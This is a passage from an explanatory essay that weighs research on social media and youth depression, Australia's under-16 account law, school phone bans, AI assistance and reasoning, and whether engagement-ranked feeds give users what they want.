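Many other studies follow the same young people over time. PsyPost's *Massive analysis of longitudinal data* describes a pooled analysis of such research, with an average follow-up of about two and a half years. Children who used social media more went on to have more depression, anxiety, behavioural problems and thoughts of self-injury. Like the Stockholm study of sleep, this research does not rule out that other differences between heavy and light users might explain the link.

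A stricter method compares each child with his or her own usual level, as the study of phone use after 10 p.m. did for single nights. Researchers check whether a year of unusually heavy use for a child comes before a year of unusually bad symptoms, and whether a year of unusually bad symptoms comes before a year of unusually heavy use.

Jason Nagata, a paediatrician at the University of California, San Francisco, and colleagues followed nearly 12,000 American children from age 9 or 10 to age 12 or 13. Average social media use rose from 7 to 73 minutes a day. When a child's use went up, depressive symptoms tended to rise later, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use, according to UCSF's *Yes, social media might be making kids depressed* (2025). This is evidence against the view that the link exists mainly because depressed children use more social media, at least before the teenage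 years. UCSF also reports that symptoms rose by 35% on average over the study, but this doesn't show much, since the children were also getting closer to puberty.

Nagata's later study, in *Pediatrics*, found influence in both directions among 11,279 participants in the same national project, who were 12 on average at the first of five yearly assessments. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*, reports that increases in compulsive use and in depressive symptoms tended to predict each other during the middle teenage years, particularly among girls, but that there was no such cycle with anxiety.

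Participants with a social media account rated six signs of addiction from 1 (never) to 6 (very often). The signs included constantly thinking about social media, feeling restless without it and failing to cut back. Averages stayed between 1.86 and 2.10, so most teenagers reported these signs rarely. Parents rated the symptoms of depression and anxiety. This means a teenager's low mood on the day of the survey can't affect both measures, but parents miss much of what their children feel.

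The measure of compulsive use may partly explain the cycle. One of its six signs is using social media to lift a bad mood, and a teenager who is becoming depressed has more bad moods to lift. Events such as bullying or a parents' divorce could also raise scores for both compulsive use and depression. The absence of a cycle for anxiety is weak evidence against this second explanation, since such events would probably make teenagers anxious too.

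Age seems to matter in Orben and Przybylski's own work too. In a 2022 study they and others conducted of more than 17,000 British people aged 10 to 21, higher social media use predicted later falls in life satisfaction only at certain ages, which differed for girls and boys. Dolan also describes a longitudinal study that found no link between the number of likes and posts and later depression or anxiety. Averages over all ages and kinds of use would hide such differences.

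### Hours or habits

Researchers on both sides have been moving away from total screen time as a measure. *One social media habit linked to anxiety and depression in teens* (Laws, 2026) describes a Norwegian study that asked more than 4,000 adolescents, with an average age of 14, about five behaviours on social media. Social comparison accounted for 20 to 26% of the variation in symptoms of depression and two anxiety disorders, while experiencing hostility from others accounted for 3 to 6%.

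The figure for comparing oneself with others is at least fifty times the 0.4% that Orben and Przybylski found for technology use in general. Most of that gap probably does not reflect harm. Depressed people tend to judge themselves unfavourably against others, online and off, so a question about painful comparisons partly measures depression. Still, the college study provides independent evidence that comparison plays a role, and the cause in that study was the arrival of a website.

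RAND, an American research institute, surveyed 1,000 people aged 12 to 21 between April and June 2026 about screen use for entertainment. RAND's *Study Finds Problematic Media Use Patterns Common Among Young People* (2026) reports that 40% met the criteria for "media misuse", defined as heavy use together with either habits such as looking at a screen in bed when they are trying to fall asleep, or regular contact with material that could harm them. Another 7% reported symptoms of a possible disorder, such as failing to cut back or continuing despite harm to sleep or school.

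| Pattern of use | Definition | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Binge use | At least 4 hours in a row in the past week | Nearly half |
| Heavy use | At least 9 hours in one day, or 60 in the past week | 30% |
| High-intensity use | At least 12 hours on one day in the past week | 12% |

Eight hours of sleep and seven at school leave about nine hours in a school day, so many of the nine-hour days were presumably weekends or included time when a screen was on during something else. The threshold for binge use is low, since two long films in a row would meet it. The 40% figure is also hard to interpret. More young people met the criteria for misuse than for heavy use, so the misuse criteria can't require nine hours a day or sixty hours a week.

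The survey shows that long hours are common, but not that they cause illness. A category covering two-fifths of young people is also too broad to identify those most at risk. The 7% group is probably a better guide, because its criteria include lost control and perceived harm.

### What trials add

Randomised trials address reverse causation directly, but most recruit adults or university students. The largest, described earlier, found that quitting Facebook improved mood by 0.060 standard deviations. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson, who doubted that people would notice such a small effect, combined 27 of these trials in 2024 and found an average effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. Haidt and his collaborator Zach Rausch found improvement in breaks of several weeks, and replied that Ferguson had mixed these with breaks of a few days, when people may mostly feel deprived.

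Their objection is reasonable, though sorting trials by length after seeing the results makes it easy to find a pattern. People who start out unwell may gain more than average from cutting back. Young adults who use social media a lot and have symptoms of depression or anxiety may benefit, according to Psychiatric News' *Reduced Social Media Use Improves Well-Being in High-Risk Young Adults* (2026), which describes a population-based study in *JAMA Pediatrics*.

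None of these trials removes social media from a whole group of friends at an age when Haidt argues it does the most damage. Governments are now trying something close to that.

### Australia's minimum age

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts. Platforms that fail to do so face penalties, but children and parents do not. The online safety regulator, eSafety, considers that the law covers ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube.

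The platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. *Evaluation of the Social Media Minimum Age on Australian Young People*, a study protocol, estimated that the law would affect about 1.2 million young people. That is about four accounts for each of them, but it doesn't show near-total enforcement, because children often have several accounts and can open new ones.

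Surveys of the children give a better idea of what happened. For *Early days, early insights* (2026), eSafety questioned the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the law took effect and again in March and April 2026.

| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Have an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
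| Think most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Think children without social media are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parent unaware that the child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Half of the children who still had an account said this was because the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age. Children could also use a parent's or a friend's account. The law regulates accounts, so a child can still open YouTube without logging in and watch what it recommends.

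Sleep quality, self-esteem, wellbeing and psychological distress did not change. Children saw friends and played sport about as often as before. They did more homework, probably because the first survey fell at the end of the Australian school year. They also used messaging apps and online games more often, much as adults who quit Facebook moved to other apps. When eSafety asked children how the law had affected them, 65.4% said it had made no difference, 19.9% reported a negative effect and 11.5% a positive one.

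This is very weak evidence that social media is harmless. On balance, about ten children in a hundred lost their accounts. If each of them improved by the 0.060 SD that adults gained from quitting Facebook, the average across all the children would improve by 0.006 SD. A survey of this size can detect a change of at least about 0.08 SD at eSafety's strict threshold, assuming that children's two sets of answers correlate at around 0.6. For the average to change that much, each child who lost an account would have had to improve by nearly 0.8 SD. eSafety considers it too early to judge the outcomes.

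Other early data also show that use fell only a little. An evaluation in the *BMJ* found that time on social media fell from 3.40 to 3.13 on the study's scale among 14- and 15-year-olds, and held steady among 12- and 13-year-olds and those over 16. University of Newcastle's *Australia's social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026) describes this as no substantive change. Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia's Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily* reports that teenagers got around the law by using other people's accounts, fake accounts and private browsers.

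Those figures are self-reported, and a law against having accounts gives teenagers a reason to underreport their use. Data from parental-control software avoid this problem. They show that the number of 13- to 15-year-olds on TikTok and Snapchat fell between December and February, but more than 20% still used the apps, according to The Star's *One-fifth of Australian teens still use TikTok, SnapChat after social media ban* (2026). Parents who install such software are probably stricter than most, so use among other teenagers may be higher.

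Changes in what children believe about their peers may matter more than the lost accounts. One child aged 13 to 15 told eSafety they felt less left out because fewer of their friends had social media. If children feel pressure to join because everyone else is there, a law that takes whole groups off social media could help even those who never wanted an account.

### Phones in schools

School phone bans cover only part of the day, and teenagers can use their phones more in the evening. In 2025 Victoria Goodyear and colleagues compared pupils at 30 English secondary schools, some with restrictive phone rules and some with permissive ones. Pupils under restrictive rules spent about 40 minutes less on their phones during school, but their total phone use was no lower and their mental wellbeing no better. The study did not follow schools as they changed their rules, so it can't rule out that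 schools with more troubled pupils adopted stricter rules.

Sara Abrahamsson's 2024 study of Norwegian middle schools used the timing of smartphone bans to estimate their effects, much as the college study used the timing of Facebook's arrival. After a ban, girls' visits to specialists for psychological problems fell by about 60%, and bullying declined. An effect that large is hard to reconcile with the rest of the research, so it needs confirmation from other countries. Even if it holds up, the bans may have worked by reducing bullying and interruptions in class, which would not show that spending evenings on social media causes depression.

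### Evidence that would settle it

The most useful trial would randomise whole schools or year groups, so that friends gave up social media together. To detect an effect of 0.06 SD by the usual statistical standards, it would need about 4,400 pupils in each group if pupils were independent of one another. But pupils at the same school resemble each other. If 2% of the variation in wellbeing lies between schools, and each school has 200 participants, the trial would need nearly 22,000 pupils, or about 110 schools, in each group. If only half the pupils complied, the number needed would quadruple. Measuring everyone's wellbeing beforehand would reduce these numbers considerably.

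Australia could supply similar evidence more cheaply if platforms start enforcing the age limit. Researchers could compare teenagers just under 16 with those just over 16, and Australian children with children in New Zealand. eSafety plans surveys at 12 and 24 months, and its evaluation also uses phone tracking and administrative data, so it need not rely only on what children report. If use among under-16s fell by half and, two years later, girls' distress had not improved relative to these comparison groups, that would be strong evidence against Haidt and Twenge's explanation of the trend. If distress fell most where use fell most, reverse causation couldn't explain the pattern, because the law would have caused the drop in use.

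Haidt and Twenge could still argue that closing an account at 14 doesn't undo harm done at 12. Children who were 10 or younger when the law began would be a better test, because they may never have had an account. The oldest of them turn 15 in 2030.

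## Is less attention left for thought and public debate?

Deliberation is sustained thought about what to believe or do, alone or with other people. It needs uninterrupted time and skills such as keeping an argument in mind long enough to notice its flaws. Feeds and chatbots could reduce deliberation by taking up the time or weakening the skills. The effect on skills is harder to reverse, because a person can stop using an app in a day, but someone who never learned to weigh an argument needs longer to catch up.

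### Twenty-one seconds a day

No time-use survey has a category for deliberation. Reading comes closest, and Americans read for personal interest for an average of 16 minutes a day in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Americans age 15 and over read for an average of 16 minutes* (2026). People over 65 read for about 32 minutes and those under 35 for about 10. These figures include thrillers but exclude reading for work, such as contracts. The survey diaries also record 21 minutes of "relaxing and thinking", a category that doesn't separate deliberation from idleness.

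Public affairs take up much less time, at least on phones. *Digital News Consumption* (Aridor, Dekel and colleagues, 2026) used data from an Android app that checked several thousand Americans' screens every three seconds for more than 500 election terms, such as "ballot" and the names of politicians. In the two months before the 2024 presidential election, the median person had such a term on screen for 21 seconds a day, out of about five and a half hours of phone use. The names of all the members of Congress together appeared for 0.4 seconds. The median person saw 13 terms a day, a little over half the number in one political article in the *New York Times*. Around 60% of these sightings had at most one other within ten minutes, which suggests glimpses rather than reading.

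Exposure barely rose as the vote approached, although it jumped by 44% on the day Kamala Harris debated Donald Trump. People at the 90th percentile saw more than 50 times as much as people at the 10th.

The method would miss election reading on screens that contain none of the terms, but this matters little, since the terms appear in about 87% of 250-word passages from election articles. The larger gap is that the app recorded nothing from televisions, radios, laptops or conversations. *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about half of online adults in 48 countries still got news from television in a given week in 2026. The 21 seconds therefore cover only the election content people see on their phones.

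PsyPost's *Most political content on smartphones appears in brief, fleeting bursts* describes a separate study that found political content in just under 2% of screenshots from participants' phones. Participants used their phones for 4.6 hours a day, so that comes to about five minutes of political content a day. This average is much higher than Aridor's median, partly because a few people saw far more than the rest. One participant averaged over an hour a day, while many saw politics for a few seconds.

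Social media supplied over thirty times as much election exposure on people's phones as news apps did, so feeds largely determine which political content people see there. But Aridor and colleagues also found that differences between people explained more of the variation than differences between apps. Some people seek out politics on whatever app they use, and others would probably ignore it on any app.

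### What television did to voters

Earlier generations may also have paid little attention to politics, so low attention today doesn't show that phones reduced it. Television provides a better test, since it reached different places at different times for reasons that had little to do with politics.

The United States licensed commercial television in 1941, but the government banned new stations during the war. The regulator then stopped issuing licences from 1948 to 1952 while it dealt with interference. Some cities therefore got television more than ten years before others, and their signals reached nearby rural counties. *Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow, 2006) used this staggered arrival to estimate television's effect on turnout, much as the college study used the staggered arrival of Facebook.

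Television cut turnout in off-year elections, when Americans vote for Congress but not for president, by 2% per decade. That explains about half of the fall in off-year turnout since the 1950s. The estimated effect in presidential years was smaller and not statistically significant. Newspaper and radio use dropped sharply when television arrived, and in 1952 people in counties with television were less likely to be able to name the candidates, especially those for Congress. Television news covered national politics but gave little coverage to local races. Off-year turnout fell further where one station's area contained many congressional districts, so that each race could get less airtime.

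Television had the opposite effect in Norway. *The Impact of State Television on Voter Turnout* (Sorensen, 2016) used the spread of public television in the 1960s and 1970s, which depended mostly on geography, and found a modest rise in turnout. Norwegian television immediately became a major source of political information and increased interest in politics. Norwegians presumably also gave up other activities to watch it, so the hours a medium takes can't by themselves explain its effect on public debate. The effect also depends on what the medium shows and what people stop reading.

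Both studies measure voting and political knowledge, and neither shows that television made people worse at thinking. Evidence on thinking ability comes from Italy, where Silvio Berlusconi's entertainment channels spread region by region in the early 1980s. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) finds that people who watched them as children were less cognitively sophisticated and less civic-minded as adults, and that areas with early access voted more for Berlusconi's party. *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Angelucci and De Sio, 2023) suggests that the programmes changed votes by promoting particular values rather than by lowering ability. Both explanations could be true. If today's feeds affect children in ways that take decades to appear, those effects would be hard to detect now.

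### Do people think less when AI helps?

The phone-blocking trial described earlier improved people's sustained attention, but that is only one part of deliberation. Experiments with chatbots test reasoning more directly.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly, chosen at random. People did better when the assistant was right and worse when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call the habit of adopting its answers with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

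Incentives raised the share of faulty advice that people rejected from 20% to 42% in one experiment, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. People could therefore still think for themselves but had chosen not to, which is often sensible when the assistant is usually right. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect that holds even when the advice is wrong and accuracy is rewarded.

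*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,222 people, that tested how people do after an AI assistant is taken away. Two used fractions and the third, with 201 people, used reading comprehension. In the fraction experiments, a randomly chosen group practised with a chatbot that already had the answers, while the others practised alone. Everyone was then given three problems to solve without help, and could skip any of them.

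| Group | People | Problems solved without help | Problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: practised with AI | 185 | 57% | 20% |
| Experiment 1: practised alone | 120 | 74% | 11% |
| Experiment 2: practised with AI | 308 | 71% | 10% |
| Experiment 2: practised alone | 277 | 77% | 7% |

Liu and colleagues' exclusion rule inflated the gap in the first experiment. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, which removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 who could ask the chatbot, so the weakest participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a test given before practice. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

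In the second experiment, people who said they mainly asked the chatbot for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use the chatbot, so this gap partly reflects what kind of person asks for answers. For example, those who had the chatbot but ignored it solved 89%, compared with 77% for people who never had one, even though neither group used AI and their scores before practice were similar.

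The trials do show that people who let AI do their practice learn less from it, which is different from losing a skill they already had. The sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, participants had no financial reason to try hard, and the chatbot disappeared without warning, which may have annoyed them. Liu and colleagues cite a longer trial in which high-school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it, but a version designed to guide them rather than answer for them reduced the harm.

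Classroom research is more positive. A meta-analysis of 24 studies, *Fostering Higher-Order Thinking with Generative AI*, found that AI improved students' higher-order thinking by 0.64 standard deviations, a large effect for education. *Color Me Confounded* criticises such comparisons. If the class that gets ChatGPT also gets new exercises or a keener teacher, researchers can't tell which of them helped. And if students can still use the chatbot when they are tested, the gain is in what they can produce with help. Liu's participants had that kind of gain too, until they lost access to the AI.

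### When good advice stops people learning

A person who learns less from practice also has less to teach others. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model what happens when everyone does this at once. Their model distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. In its simplest version a person's payoff is

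G(X) × G(Y) − eᵅ/α

where X is the precision of the community's general knowledge, Y is the precision of what the person knows about their own case, and G is the chance that an estimate of that precision is close enough to the truth. The last term is the cost of learning effort e, and α, which is greater than 1, sets how quickly that cost rises. Y adds up what the person already knew, what they learn through effort and what an AI tells them.

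If AI advice raises precision Y from 1 to 4, the chance of getting one's own case right rises from 68% to 95%. A little extra precision is then worth about a ninth as much as before, so people study less. Each person is better off because they get a better answer with less work.

The harm comes later. Besides teaching people about their own cases, effort adds to a shared stock of general knowledge, which becomes outdated as the world changes. When people study less, the next generation inherits a smaller stock. Because the payoff depends on the product of the two kinds of knowledge, a smaller stock also makes learning about one's own case less valuable, so that generation studies even less.

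Whether shared knowledge collapses depends on how strongly people's effort to learn responds to its reward, which the model measures as 1/(α − 1). At a value of 4, a 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by about a third. Above 4, shared knowledge can fall to zero and stay there, and once AI advice is accurate enough, it always does, wherever it starts. Below 4, it doesn't collapse, but it still shrinks as advice improves. In the model, people are best off with AI of intermediate accuracy, so Acemoglu and colleagues consider having regulators add noise to its advice. This would give today's patients worse advice for the sake of future ones.

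The assumption I would expect a critic to attack is that knowledge of one's own case is worthless without general knowledge held by people.

When an AI identifies a disease and recommends the right drug, the patient benefits without understanding either. Acemoglu and colleagues can reply that AI systems learn from what people discover and write down, so the AI's advice would eventually get worse too.

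It is easier to accept that learners ignore what they add to shared knowledge. A programmer who fixes a rare bug, for example, gains little from writing up the solution for strangers. Activity on the programming site Stack Overflow has already fallen as people turn to chatbots. This fits the first step of the argument, but it doesn't show that programmers collectively know less.

The basic model also assumes that AI gives only personal advice. If AI also helps people pool their knowledge, shared knowledge still declines unless pooling improves fast enough to outweigh the lost effort. If AI makes its own discoveries, shared knowledge settles at a low level instead of zero, and the result no longer holds if AI can fully replace human discovery. Acemoglu and colleagues think AI discovery works best where software can check the answer, as in formal proofs. Much of public debate is about questions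 whose answers software can't check.

### Other people as a filter

*The Economic Epidemiology of Ideas* (McAdams, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result about the attention people give one another. In its model, people hear new ideas directly from producers or second-hand from others. They judge each idea imperfectly, keep those that seem likely enough to be true, and pass on only those.

In McAdams's numerical example, 20 of every 100 new ideas are true. People keep about 8.5 of the true ones and 9.3 of the 80 false ones, so 48% of what they keep is true. If someone hears only these ideas and filters them again, about 59% of what that person keeps is true. When listening to others becomes easier, people hear more ideas second-hand and filter them more often, so their beliefs become more accurate. That makes listening more worthwhile, so they do more of it.

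Cheaper production, by contrast, lowers accuracy, because more ideas circulate and each one passes through fewer people. In one version of the example, a modest drop in production costs lowers the share of true beliefs from 67% to 50%, because people abruptly no longer find it worthwhile to listen to one another. Generative AI makes news much cheaper to produce, as Capozza and colleagues note, so it could reduce accuracy in this way even if none of the new material were deliberately false.

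The filter also depends on people judging ideas independently. McAdams points out that if everyone checked a claim in the same place, such as Wikipedia, their judgements would be correlated, and in the extreme case everyone would keep an idea or everyone would reject it. A chatbot that millions of people consult could have the same effect. If they accept its answers as readily as the participants in the puzzle experiments did, its mistakes could spread from person to person without anyone catching them.

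## Does time spent show what users want?

Time that a feed takes from sleep or friends is a loss only if the user would rather have kept it. Economists usually infer what people prefer from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. By this reasoning, someone who watches videos for an hour when they could have phoned a friend prefers the videos, at least at that moment. Recommender systems rely on the same reasoning when they treat a click as a sign of what the user wants.

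This default means no one has to judge how other people should live, and platform data seem to support it. Cunningham reports in *Ranking by Engagement* that users whose feeds rank posts by predicted engagement consistently show much higher long-run retention than users with chronological feeds. If ranking only tricked people, one might expect them to leave over the months. Capozza and colleagues describe an experiment with 8 million users in which an Indian platform replaced ranked posts with random ones, and use fell by 35%.

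People also value these apps highly. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) cites estimates that individual platforms give Americans from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay.

### Chips, salad and impulse

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that tries to please its users but can observe only what they do. The paper introduces the model with the example of a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping the host will take it away.

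In the model, each item in a feed has some chance, p, of appealing to the user's impulses. When it does, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the user thinks about it and leaves if they have had enough. After each item there is a chance, q, that they still want more on reflection. An item is worth v on average while they want it and nothing afterwards, and the same time spent elsewhere is always worth W. This gives, on average,

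session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wants, and the second covers the items they watch on impulse afterwards. Users know they are prone to this impulsive watching, so they don't open the app if they expect the net value to be negative.

Suppose a platform can fill its feed with cooking lessons or prank clips. Either kind of video is worth 2 to someone who wants it, and the time spent watching it is worth 1 elsewhere. Users want five lessons (q = 0.8) or four clips (q = 0.75). The lessons never trigger an impulse, but the platform can choose how tempting the clips are.

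| Feed | Videos wanted | Watched on impulse | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons (p = 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Clips (p = 0.5) | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Clips (p = 0.75) | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Clips (p = 0.8) | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Clips (p = 0.81) | none | none | 0 | 0 |

A platform that compares the lessons with the clips at p = 0.75 finds that users watch seven clips per session but only five lessons. It switches to the clips, which give users a fifth as much value. As it picks more tempting clips, sessions get longer until p passes 0.8, when users abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only temptation varies, the longest sessions always give the user zero net value. Even a browser plug-in designed to re-rank the feed for the user's benefit would make the same mistake if it learned only from behaviour.

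Temptation can also rise with quality, since a gripping video is often a better one. Suppose a clip's value is 2 + p. As p rises from 0 to 0.5, net value rises from 4 to 5 and sessions lengthen from four clips to five. As p rises further to about 0.88, sessions lengthen to more than eleven clips while net value falls to zero. Longer sessions therefore go with higher net value up to p = 0.5 and lower net value beyond it, so session length alone doesn't show which side of that point a feed is on.

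In the model, the user's considered preferences count as the real ones. That is debatable, because some people tell themselves they ought to want cooking lessons but are happy with the clips. The assumption is more convincing if people act on their wish to watch less when they get the chance.

### Paying people to cut back, and letting them lock their phones

For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones in 2020 and recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They looked for two components of addiction. One is habit formation, where using an app today makes people want it more tomorrow. The other is a lack of self-control, where people use an app more than they would have chosen in advance.

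To test for habit, researchers offered a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments ended, the group used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than people who were not offered payment, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. This suggests habit, because use would have returned to normal at once if people had cut back only for the money.

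To test for self-control problems, one experiment let randomly chosen participants set a daily time limit for each app, starting the next day. Most could not override a limit immediately. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set ones that constrained them and kept them through the last weeks of the experiment. Over twelve weeks, participants offered the limits averaged 22 minutes a day less use, a 16% reduction. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which they would have no reason to do if their app use always matched what they wanted.

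The 22 minutes understate the long-run effect of self-control problems, because extra use today also strengthens the habit. Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that, without self-control problems, participants would use these apps for 48 fewer minutes a day, a 31% reduction.

The estimate depends on assumptions about how demand responds to cost and how quickly habits fade. The researchers guided participants through setting limits, and expect that only offering the feature would have had less effect. Participants chose to join during the first months of the pandemic, but weighting the sample to look more like the country raises the estimate. The experiment predates the spread of short videos across most of these apps, so the figure for today's feeds could well differ.

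The 31% is an average, and participants varied widely. Self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change their phone use at all. Two users who spend the same time on the same app may therefore differ greatly in how well that time reflects what they want.

The cost of the overuse looks surprisingly small. Under simplifying assumptions, Allcott and colleagues estimate it at $4.62 per person over three weeks. Overuse of 48 minutes a day adds up to nearly 17 hours in that time, so each hour costs about 27 cents. The total across all American users is about $20 billion a year, well below the estimated value of even one large platform. So people can overuse social media and still be better off with it.

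But these valuations measure the benefit to each user in isolation. Some people would prefer that an app didn't exist, and stay on it only because leaving alone would cut them off from everyone else. One study that Allcott and colleagues cite found that the overall benefit of social media turned negative once the harm to people who don't use it was counted.

Users in Kleinberg's model avoid bad apps, which also requires them to foresee how long they will stay. Participants without limits or payments underestimated their future use by about 4%, even though the researchers had just reminded them how much they used the apps. An error that small would keep people on an app only slightly past the point where it stopped being worthwhile.

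### When rankings and ratings disagree

Researchers can also ask people whether they want the posts an engagement ranking selects. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for their paper *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

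When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, participants rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent tweets, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer, yet it was hardly any closer to what participants said they wanted. The algorithm's choices also expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents.

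Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed made of each person's ten highest-rated tweets. It contained less anger and partisanship than the algorithm's feed, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents stayed about as common, so following people's considered preferences can also be bad for public debate. The simulation could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked by the algorithm, so a platform with millions of posts might find civil tweets from opponents that users would welcome.

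What news readers click on also differs from what they ask for or pay for. In headline experiments that Capozza and colleagues review, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%. But when researchers built a news app that let readers change how it presented a story, hardly anyone asked for a more negative version, and by far the most popular option removed opinion. Another study looked at which articles readers were trying to read when they hit a paywall and subscribed. Readers were far more willing to pay for investigative journalism and local politics than their clicks suggested.

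### Recommendations that help people find things

This doesn't mean personalised recommendations are bad for users in general. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) modelled the choices of two million Netflix users among about 7,000 titles. It estimates that engagement, measured by whether people watch something on a given day, would fall by 12% if Netflix recommended the most popular titles to everyone and by 4% if it went back to the kind of algorithm it used ten years earlier.

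Zielnicki and colleagues also break down the gap in viewing between a typical user who gets a recommendation for a title and an average user who doesn't. About 51% of the gap reflects the first user's existing taste for the title, 42% comes from choosing people whom the recommendation influences especially strongly, and only 7% comes from the effect that a recommendation would have on anyone. The recommender therefore works mostly by matching titles to people, though the 42% could include people who are easily tempted as well as people who would otherwise have missed something they like. The researchers make no precise claims about the value to users.

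*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence from an experiment on 8.5 million Netflix subscribers. For 60 days in 2025, Netflix froze the recommender for a control group while other users got every improvement. The improvements increased viewing time by 0.37%, the number of positive ratings by 0.57%, and the number of titles people watched for at least 15, 30 or 45 minutes or to the end by about 1.3%. The average title was about as good a match as before, so viewers found more titles they liked while watching only slightly longer.

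All of these researchers worked for Netflix, and even a good match doesn't show that people wanted to spend the time, since someone who meant to go to bed may stay up to finish an excellent film. Still, one would expect these results if engagement mostly followed value on Netflix. A Netflix viewer usually picks a title from a page before committing an hour or more to it. On a feed of short videos, the next item starts within seconds, so viewers have many more chances to act on impulse.

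### Paying attention before knowing the quality

Unlike money, attention can't be recovered once it is spent. In a conference talk, the philosopher Jovy Chan (2026) argues that this causes a market failure on social media, because viewers have to give a post their attention before they can tell whether it is any good. In economic theory, bad products tend to drive out good ones when buyers can't judge quality in advance.

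Suppose a careful video costs $500 to make and a careless one costs $50, and either gets enough clicks to earn $300. Only the careless video makes a profit, so careful producers give up, even if every viewer would have preferred their work. Paying by the click causes this failure even when viewers have no trouble controlling their impulses.

Platforms that rank by watch time can limit the spread of bad videos. If viewers leave a video after five seconds, the system will show it to fewer people. Platforms can also let viewers follow creators they trust. These remedies work best when viewers can recognise poor quality after watching. They do little about a false health claim in a well-made video, because viewers may watch to the end and never learn that the claim was false.

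### Asking for something better than clicks

A platform could misread what its users want, or it could understand them and still show them something else, such as an advertisement. *Push and Pull* (Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent, 2024) proposes a measure of the second problem called "pull", which is the value a platform delivers to a user as a share of what it could deliver given what it knows about that user's preferences. Pull doesn't detect the first problem, because it relies on the platform's own inferences about those preferences. A platform that mistook the prank clips for what users wanted, and showed them nothing else, would get a perfect score.

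The most common way to correct such misreadings is to ask users. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) summarises a workshop of 18 experts, most of them from seven large platforms. They concluded that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention, and that adding quality measures and surveys about individual posts can increase it further. But very few users answer surveys, and a recommender has to score every post for every user.

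Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks randomly chosen viewers to rate how well a video matches their interests, from 1 to 5. Meta trained a small model on the answers to estimate how other viewers would rate other videos. Of the videos that Meta's earlier rules had identified as matching a user's interests, only 48.3% did so by the user's own rating. The new model raised that share to 63.2%. When Meta tested the model on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

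Here, what users said they liked also held their attention. This is encouraging for satisfaction, but it doesn't show whether they wanted to spend that much time watching. A video can match someone's interests perfectly at one in the morning, even if they would rather be asleep.

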